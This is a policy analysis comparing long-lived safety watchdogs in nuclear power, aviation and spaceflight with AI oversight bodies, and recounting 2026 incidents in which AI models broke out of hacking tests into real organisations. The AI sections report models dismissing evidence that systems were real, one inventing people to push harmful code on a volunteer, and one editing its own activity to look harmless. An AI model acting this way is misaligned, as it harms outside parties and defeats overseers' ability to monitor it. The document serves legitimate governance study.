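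INPO teams that include experienced staff from other plants inspect each site about every two years and report privately to its managers. Chief executives must attend a meeting to discuss the results, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). In the same article, the chairman of one power company said he knew more about what was happening at his two reactors than at his coal plants. Between visits, INPO collects reports of equipment failures and operating errors and sends the important ones to every plant. The founding *Discussion Paper on the Establishment of an Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* included this exchange of experience among the institute's purposes.

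INPO has sometimes needed government action to make its criticism effective. It had criticised the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a damning assessment, and the company's top executives left. INPO also missed the damage at Davis-Besse, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor lid, leaving only a lining about a centimetre thick.

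INPO still inspects every American commercial nuclear plant, and no accident in the country since 1979 has been as serious as Three Mile Island. NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), a report from the industry's trade association, credits the industry's improvement to the utilities' safety culture, a strong regulator and INPO. Outsiders can't separate these causes, partly because INPO keeps its evaluations secret. The secrecy probably makes plant staff franker with inspectors, but it could also let a decline in INPO's standards go unnoticed for years.

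### Confidential reports from pilots

On 1 December 1974 a TWA crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood their instructions, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

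The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to send evidence of their own mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. In April 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over the reports under an agreement with the FAA. The FAA pays for the system, and NASA runs it through a contractor.

Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can file reports. Analysts read each one, remove anything that identifies the people involved, and alert the FAA or an airline to urgent hazards. They also publish a monthly newsletter. An FAA regulation bars the agency from using the reports to punish people, except for accidents or crimes. A pilot who breaks a rule by mistake and files a report within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension.

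ASRS therefore has a steady supply of work that doesn't depend on anyone remembering the 1974 crash. Reports rose from about 400 a month in the early years to more than 8,000 a month by the late 2010s, even as airline travel became much safer. Reports increased because more people had a reason to file them and airlines began forwarding reports from their own programmes. The system entered its fiftieth year in 2025, although it has no founding statute and relies on a regulator's budget.

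Having many reports of a danger does not guarantee that anyone will act on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, then reviewed records of earlier flights there. It found 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and an airliner had come within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. Pilots had also reported close calls through voluntary programmes. The Federal Aviation Administration had the information but left the helicopter route open.

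### How NASA's vigilance decayed

NASA ran the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) for aviation while its own safety practices were weakening. After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven crew members, the agency stopped flights for 32 months, redesigned the faulty booster joint and created a headquarters office for safety. In 1987 it added a confidential reporting system for its own staff, modelled on ASRS.

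The shuttle then flew 87 successful missions before February 2003, when NASA lost Columbia because foam insulation from the fuel tank had made a hole in the wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that foam had come off on more than 80 per cent of the missions for which it had pictures. Engineers at first treated this as a serious problem, because the shuttle's design did not allow for it. After many safe landings, managers came to treat it as a maintenance matter. After foam damaged Atlantis's booster in October 2002, they asked for a study but let its deadline slip until after Columbia's launch. During Columbia's last flight, they turned down engineers' requests for pictures of the wing.

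The Columbia board concluded that conditions from the time of Challenger had returned, including schedule pressure and "a silent safety program". The shuttle programme had lost about 40 per cent of its purchasing power in a decade, and its workforce had shrunk from about 30,000 in 1993 to about 17,500 in 2002. The headquarters safety office had never had direct authority over the safety staff at NASA's centres, whose funding came from the programmes they were supposed to check.

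Freudenburg's theory predicts the budget cuts and the boredom, but the timing fits it less well. The cuts came largely from a political decision to make the shuttle cheaper to run, and the foam repeatedly reminded NASA of danger during the supposedly quiet years.

Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel as an outside watchdog for NASA after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967. In 2002, the panel's departing chairman told Congress that he had never been so worried about the shuttle's safety. But the panel could only advise, and NASA faced no immediate consequences for ignoring it. All the panel's members resigned in September 2003 after criticism of its effectiveness.

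### Near misses against law and money

The Alaskan council, INPO and ASRS may have survived because near misses kept reminding people of the danger. In Alaska, for example, a tug that had been checking for ice in 2009 hit the same reef as the Exxon Valdez, and snow damaged vents on the terminal's oil tanks in 2022. Alternatively, laws and secure funding may have protected these bodies whether or not anything went wrong. The two bodies that decayed help to test both explanations.

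| Body | Legal basis | Who pays | Near misses | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prince William Sound council | Statute and contract | Oil industry | Regular | Active |
| INPO | None of its own | Nuclear companies | Regular | Active |
| ASRS | Agreement between agencies, plus a regulation | FAA | Thousands of reports a month | Active |
| Joint Pipeline Office | Agreement between agencies | Member agencies, two of them reimbursed by Alyeska | Several at the terminal | Mainly meetings |
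| NASA's shuttle safety staff, 1986 to 2003 | Internal reorganisation | Mostly the programmes they checked | Foam loss on most flights | Weak by 2003 |

Near misses were not enough to keep institutions vigilant. NASA had more of them than it could investigate, and each safe landing made the next piece of falling foam seem less alarming. The vent damage and the fire at Valdez did not restore the Joint Pipeline Office's earlier role. We cannot tell whether near misses are necessary for vigilance, because all three successful bodies had them regularly.

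The explanation from law and money does better, but only in a modified form. INPO and ASRS have lasted without founding statutes, while NASA's advisory panel had one and was ignored. Industry money did not save the Joint Pipeline Office, and ASRS has survived on a government budget. If any of the successful bodies stopped work, however, somebody with influence would soon suffer. Oil companies could lose approval of their spill plans, reactor owners could lose their insurance, and pilots would lose protection from punishment. Nobody faced a comparable loss when the Joint Pipeline Office stopped publishing reports. This pattern comes from five well-known cases, so a wider search might turn up exceptions.

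Watchdogs can learn from near misses only if people have a reason to report them. In aviation, the promise of protection prompts many of these reports, which makes the two explanations hard to separate.

Foresight units would find this arrangement hard to copy. In *Two types of vigilance are essential to effective hazard management*, Goble, Bier and Renn distinguish watching for known warning signs from staying alert to the unexpected, and argue that it is hard to maintain both at once. Spill drills, plant inspections and pilots' reports mostly serve the first purpose. A unit studying dangers that have not yet appeared has no operators to inspect and few near misses to collect, so its supporters would need to find some other immediate consequence for ignoring it. Finland's report on the future, which parliament has to answer, comes close to providing one.

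## AI incidents and the watch bodies that exist for AI

In the summer of 2026, AI companies testing how well their models could hack found that some of the models had broken into the computer systems of real businesses. These near misses did little known damage and killed nobody, so they show how companies and governments respond to a warning about AI before a disaster. The official bodies that watch AI are about three years old, so their record on the four tests of durability is short.

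### Break-ins during tests

AI companies test how well a new model can hack so that they know what safeguards it needs. Testers typically describe an imaginary company to the model and tell it to find a piece of data hidden on the company's computers. They switch off the filters that normally block hacking, and most tests are supposed to run without an internet connection.

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had got out of such a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It had described a separate incident with an unreleased model a day earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the break-in a "warning shot" for the company and the world. It also acknowledges that one of the company's teams had noticed related behaviour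 in late May, but that the managers who handled a security alert in early July had not understood its significance.

The disclosure led Anthropic to start reviewing its own tests two days later. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, which Anthropic grouped into three incidents, its Claude models entered the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left a connection open. In the most serious case, the models reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's data. The two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

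Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during a test. On 18 September, after a report in The Wall Street Journal, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. Sabin writes in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) that Gemini stopped each time it identified the company as real. Google had known about the intrusions since late July but decided it did not have to tell the public, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

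Anthropic reported a fourth incident in September, bringing the total for Anthropic, Meta and Google to eight. All eight happened in tests built by Irregular, an outside security firm. Irregular told Reuters that Meta's case involved the "exact same" problem as Anthropic's (*Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026), and later said the same of Google's. The incidents were therefore less independent than the total suggests, since one fault at Irregular exposed three companies' models to the internet.

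The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, also had an incident. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that models had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and an OpenAI model took the other two. In the worst case, the model invented several people to persuade a volunteer to accept harmful code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused. Unlike Irregular, AISI had deliberately connected its test to the internet.

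### A faulty test or a faulty model

In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By September it had changed its mind, and judged that the models had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet and had been willing to do harm to complete a task (Anthropic, 2026). When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

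Both explanations have support. None of the eight break-ins would have happened if the tests had been sealed. But in a simulation of the situation built by Anthropic's researchers, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic reported that its models never tried to hide what they had done in the four incidents, but in the British test, which Anthropic had not yet assessed, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

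The answer affects what kind of watch body would be useful. Irregular could repair a faulty set-up within weeks, leaving little to monitor. If the models themselves are reckless, somebody has to check each new one, which is permanent work.

### What the incidents changed

The clearest effects are inside the companies and the British institute. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company paused hacking tests of unreleased models and some of its riskier training. It built a monitor that stops a test when a model tries to get out. It also asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to check that the test is sealed, tell the model what is off limits and monitor the run live. AISI promised live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, and is checking its old tests for similar behaviour.

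Anthropic had started much of its other security work before the incidents. In early April it moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, because its newest model was an attractive target for thieves and its own staff were using far more AI agents. Also in April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month to remove tasks that rewarded cheating. Anyone comparing the company in January and December would credit the July discoveries with improvements that began in April. OpenAI attributed its new safeguards to both the Hugging Face incident and the abilities of a model it was about to release.

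Outside evaluators also gained more access because of the incidents. METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models, signed an agreement with Anthropic for an eight-week investigation, which the two can extend. While collecting records for METR, Anthropic noticed that its first search had missed some tests, and among these it found the fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

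In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) described agreements with METR and three other organisations. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. These evaluators resemble the inspectors of the nuclear industry's INPO, but a reactor owner who left INPO would struggle to get insurance, whereas an AI company that ended its evaluators' access would, as far as is known, lose only some reputation.

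The American government's testing plans began earlier. In April Anthropic announced a model that it considered too good at hacking for general release, and by May the administration was sending what Fortune (2026) called "jumbled signals" about how to respond. A presidential order in June called for a voluntary framework under which the government would see top models up to 30 days before release. That month the Commerce Department also used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Officials had finished the framework by early August, when Reuters reported that it would not cover models that anyone can download.

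The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, is harder to attribute to the incidents. They probably contributed, since the accord came ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure and deals with safety inside companies, but the administration was already setting terms for the same firms. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so auditors hired on time will start work a month before that deadline.

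Congress may do more, since Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January. The law firm WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas on AI (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). But candidates campaigned mostly on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, and would probably have done so without the break-ins. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), strong AI legislation is much more likely than before, though it would need Trump's signature. A policy window, in Kingdon's terms, may be open, and members with a safety bill ready could use the summer's incidents to argue for it.

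### The institutes that already existed

Governments set up all the main AI watch bodies before these incidents and without an AI disaster. They therefore belong in the comparison group of bodies founded without a crisis, although their founders were worried about one.

Britain opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The institute grew out of a task force with an initial £100 million. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no founding statute, so ministers could close or merge it without a vote. It has survived a change of governing party, though in February 2025 Labour renamed it the AI Security Institute and narrowed its work to dangers such as crime and cyberattacks.

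The US institute also dates from November 2023 and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a research and standards agency. Congress gave it up to $10 million for 2024. President Trump revoked the Biden order behind it in January 2025, and in June his commerce secretary renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its name and aims changed with the party in power, but it stayed open, which is a better result than Lewis's figures on American agencies would suggest.

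There is some evidence that companies use both institutes' work. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the American centre had found two security flaws in one of its products, which OpenAI fixed within one business day. It is harder to tell whether ministers and presidents use the institutes' work. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, so outsiders cannot judge how much the centre contributes.

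The July incident also revealed a weakness at AISI, the British institute. It had allowed open internet access in hacking tests because the risk seemed acceptable with earlier models, and it admits that it did not reconsider "quickly enough as capabilities advanced". Its staff had no shortage of money or attention, but they were relying on a once reasonable judgement that had gone out of date.

### Counting incidents

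The OECD runs a public monitor of AI incidents, which collects news reports and uses AI to summarise and classify them. It was still adding entries in September, including OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). But it has at least two entries for the Meta incident, both dated 6 August. OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) reports that no damage occurred, while OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) classifies the same event as harm to property and disruption of operations. A count of entries would therefore include this event twice, once as harmless and once as harmful.

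Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that a rising count of AI incidents can mean that AI has become more dangerous, that more people are using it, or that journalists are paying more attention. Even with better editing, counts cannot separate these causes without data on how much AI was used and what share of incidents was reported.

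In the summer's figures, six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic first reviewed led to a break-in, or about 1 in 23,500. At the British institute, 10 of 122 runs included actions against outsiders, or about 1 in 12. The British rate is roughly 1,900 times higher, but much of the gap comes from how the institute tested and counted. It had deliberately opened the internet connection, some of its tasks looked impossible to solve within the rules, and it counted failed attempts as well as successful ones.

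California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report collisions, and it also records the distance driven, so researchers can calculate collisions per mile. Abraham and colleagues compared these records with the AI Incident Database, which volunteers compile mostly from news reports. The database had 75 self-driving incidents over 128 months, and incidents were added 170 days late on average. They conclude that for most kinds of AI harm, a panel of experts should judge whether incidents are rare, spreading or routine, much as health agencies declare the phases of an epidemic.

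They also describe how much the public wants such judgements. Four days after the database's staff wrote in a blog post that fraud using faked video and audio had become a standard business model, The Guardian reported the claim as the finding of a study.

### Reporting duties in Europe and California

Two laws require AI companies to report incidents to a government. One is the European Union's AI Act, which since August 2025 has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Commission gained the power to fine violators in August 2026. A voluntary code sets deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, but Meta refused to sign it.

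California's law took effect in January 2026. Large developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

California passed an AI law on expert advice, without waiting for a disaster. After vetoing a broader bill in September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom asked leading academics for recommendations. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) proposed a system for reporting harmful events, outside evaluations, and protection for whistleblowers. They reasoned that even perfectly designed policies cannot prevent every serious harm, and that existing regulators could act on much of what the incident reports revealed. Newsom signed the law three months later.

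Neither duty would clearly have covered the 2026 break-ins. California's definition of a critical incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk, and the European one requires serious harm, for example to health, property or essential infrastructure. Google's silence from late July to September may therefore have been legal. The AI laws mostly cover accidents that have already hurt somebody. They also offer little in return for reporting near misses, unlike the American reporting system for pilots.

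Enforcement is also untested. In February a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken the California law when it released its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI disputes this, and Fortune (2026) reported that the state's justice department would not confirm or deny any investigation.

The table scores the bodies and duties by the four tests as of December 2026.

| Body or duty | Legal basis and funding | Still exists | Keeps its resources | Keeps producing work | Work informs decisions |
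|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | No statute; department's budget | Yes, renamed 2025 | Apparently | Yes | Companies use it; ministers unclear |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | No statute; agency's annual budget | Yes, renamed 2025 | Unclear | Yes, some of it unpublished | Companies use it; White House unclear |
| OECD incident monitor | No duty to report to it; OECD's budget | Yes | Unclear | Yes, with duplicates | Little evidence |
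| EU reporting duty | EU regulation; Commission's budget | Yes | Too early | Unclear, reports confidential | Too early |
| California reporting duty | State law; state budget | Yes | Too early | First public summary due from 2027 | Too early |

The two institutes have the most expertise but the weakest legal protection. The reporting duties have a firm legal basis, but there is almost no public record of them. Carpenter and Lewis found that American agencies were most likely to close when they were about five years old, an age both institutes will reach in November 2028, the month of the next US presidential election.

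### AI in Britain's risk documents

Britain's 2025 risk register mentions AI as a chronic risk, meaning one that builds up gradually. In February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the next edition would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied that the Chronic Risks Analysis covers AI and that the science department has its own AI risk register, which includes loss of control (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He did not promise to include the scenarios in the next edition.

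On 7 July the Government Office for Science published five scenarios for the future of AI, which departments can use to test their policies (Aldane, 2026, *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*). It had also published five AI scenarios in 2023, so it did not need a crisis to start this work. A week later the UK government published the 2026 register, which still treats AI mainly as a long-term pressure on other risks. OpenAI disclosed its incident a week after that, so neither document could take account of it.

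The classification matters because only a sudden, or acute, risk gets a worst-case scenario and a lead department that has to plan for it. The government's choice is defensible, since nobody has a sound basis for estimating the likelihood of losing control of an AI system, and the register already covers some of the probable consequences, such as cyberattacks on essential services. But this approach can leave a danger off the register until it happens, as with volcanic ash. Britain's institute has now seen models act against real people without instructions to do so, which gives assessors some evidence.

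### The argument over warning shots

People who expect severe harm from AI often place some hope in a warning shot, an incident alarming enough to make governments act but small enough for society to recover from. OpenAI has called its own case a warning shot. The summer's events brought fresh calls for curbs on the technology, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026), and a group of Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its documents.

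There are good reasons to expect a more serious incident to leave lasting capacity. Incidents are frequent, so each could renew attention before interest in the last one has faded. Governments already have institutes that could spend new money within months, whereas the US Office of Financial Research had to start from nothing in 2010. AI also has organised specialists, whom Birkland found important after earthquakes. More than 1,100 AI company employees signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to back international work on ways to control the speed of AI development.

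Public concern about AI predates the incidents. In a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians, cited by Bommasani and colleagues, 48 per cent were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38 per cent were optimistic or excited. But concern about jobs or electricity bills may produce laws limited to those issues. American preparedness spending similarly narrowed after 2001.

The first reason to doubt that this capacity will last is that so much of it is voluntary. Companies can leave the White House accord, end their evaluators' access, or keep an incident quiet until a newspaper finds out, as Google did. INPO's terms are also voluntary, but its members have a financial reason to stay that AI companies lack.

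Companies also hold most of the expertise and evidence. Only Anthropic could search 481 million of its own records, and it used its own model to read the 9.2 million that an initial filter had selected. Its first search missed an incident and its first interpretation was too generous, and outsiders could not have detected either mistake. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting both itself, but a public body that relies on such candour has few other ways to learn of mistakes like these.

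Rivalry between states could instead push governments toward secrecy after an accident. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a scenario in which a US government project races to build advanced AI before other countries can. A government in that position would have reasons to hide its incidents and to treat foreign monitoring as spying. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that the present course will probably end in catastrophe, but their point about secrecy doesn't depend on that belief.

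Finally, assessments of AI go out of date within months, whereas an Alaskan inspector can use much the same knowledge of tankers for twenty years. AISI's judgement about internet access was out of date by the next generation of models, and Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal how reckless Mythos 5 could be. If an AI institute kept its staff and budget but updated its methods only every two years, roughly as often as Britain updates its risk register, it would pass three of the four tests, but its advice would become useless.

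### One contained incident

Suppose a model breaks into one company during a test, staff stop it within a day, and the company repairs the damage. The closest earlier case is the 1977 valve failure at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. It did no harm, and other plants learned nothing from it before Three Mile Island. Based on that case, we should expect changes inside the company concerned, no new public body, and a gradual return to old habits as the tests become routine.

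The analogy with nuclear power fails on communication, because AI companies run similar tests, read each other's announcements and can search old records quickly, which nuclear operators in 1977 could not do. OpenAI's disclosure prompted a competitor to search its own records within two days, and Irregular alerted the other companies within about a week. But the lesson from an AI incident may also become outdated sooner, because a rule written for one model may be too weak for its successor, whereas the valves at Three Mile Island worked like those at Davis-Besse.

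### A run of incidents

If serious AI incidents, such as harm to customers or to a hospital's computers, occur several times a year, the best guide to their effects is the record of disease outbreaks since SARS. Repeated outbreaks kept skills in use but kept preparations focused on the last threat, as the lack of a Bundibugyo vaccine showed. Similarly, a series of break-ins during tests would probably produce excellent rules for tests but do less about models already in public use.

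Doctors have little reason to hide cases of a disease they did not cause, but an AI company that reports an incident is reporting its own failure and may face a lawsuit or lose customers. Health officials also know how many people live in an affected district, while nobody outside the companies knows how many times a model has been run. Unless companies must report both incidents and use, a system modeled on disease reporting would have to rely on something like the OECD's duplicate entries.

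Frequent incidents could even reduce vigilance, as falling foam did at NASA. A hint of this appeared in August, when Irregular reassured reporters that Meta's case was the problem they had already heard about from Anthropic. Investigating monthly incidents would also keep a small institute's staff from planning, as responding to emergencies did in Britain's Cabinet Office before Covid-19.

### One catastrophe

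If an AI disaster killed thousands of people, the nearest precedent would be the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Congress would almost certainly create a large body established in law, and parts of it might keep their full size for twenty years, as the Office of the Director of National Intelligence did. The body would probably concentrate on a repeat of the disaster, and much of its work might be secret.

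Congress took 39 months to create that office. No government had opened an AI institute 39 months before December 2026, so a law that took as long to pass could easily regulate models that nobody uses any more. Congress can move faster. It created an agency for airport security within ten weeks of the attacks, but airport screening already existed and mainly needed a new owner and more money.

Barnett and Scher draw a similar conclusion about timing. They want governments to build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development, before the political will to use it exists. They acknowledge that this would be difficult, and it would need agreement between rival states. If governments built the switch and left it unused, it could also be lost to budget cuts and forgetting, as Canada's stockpile of masks was.

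The comparison with 2001 also fails because the attackers were foreign enemies whom no American politician wanted to protect, whereas an AI disaster might begin at a domestic company that supplies the government, employs most of the relevant experts and supports a large part of the stock market. In that respect it would be more like the 2008 financial crisis, after which officials needed the banks to recover while they wrote rules to restrain them. In every precedent, the country could still hold an inquiry and pass a law afterwards, but in the worst outcomes that Barnett and Scher fear, there would be no recovery during which anyone could learn.
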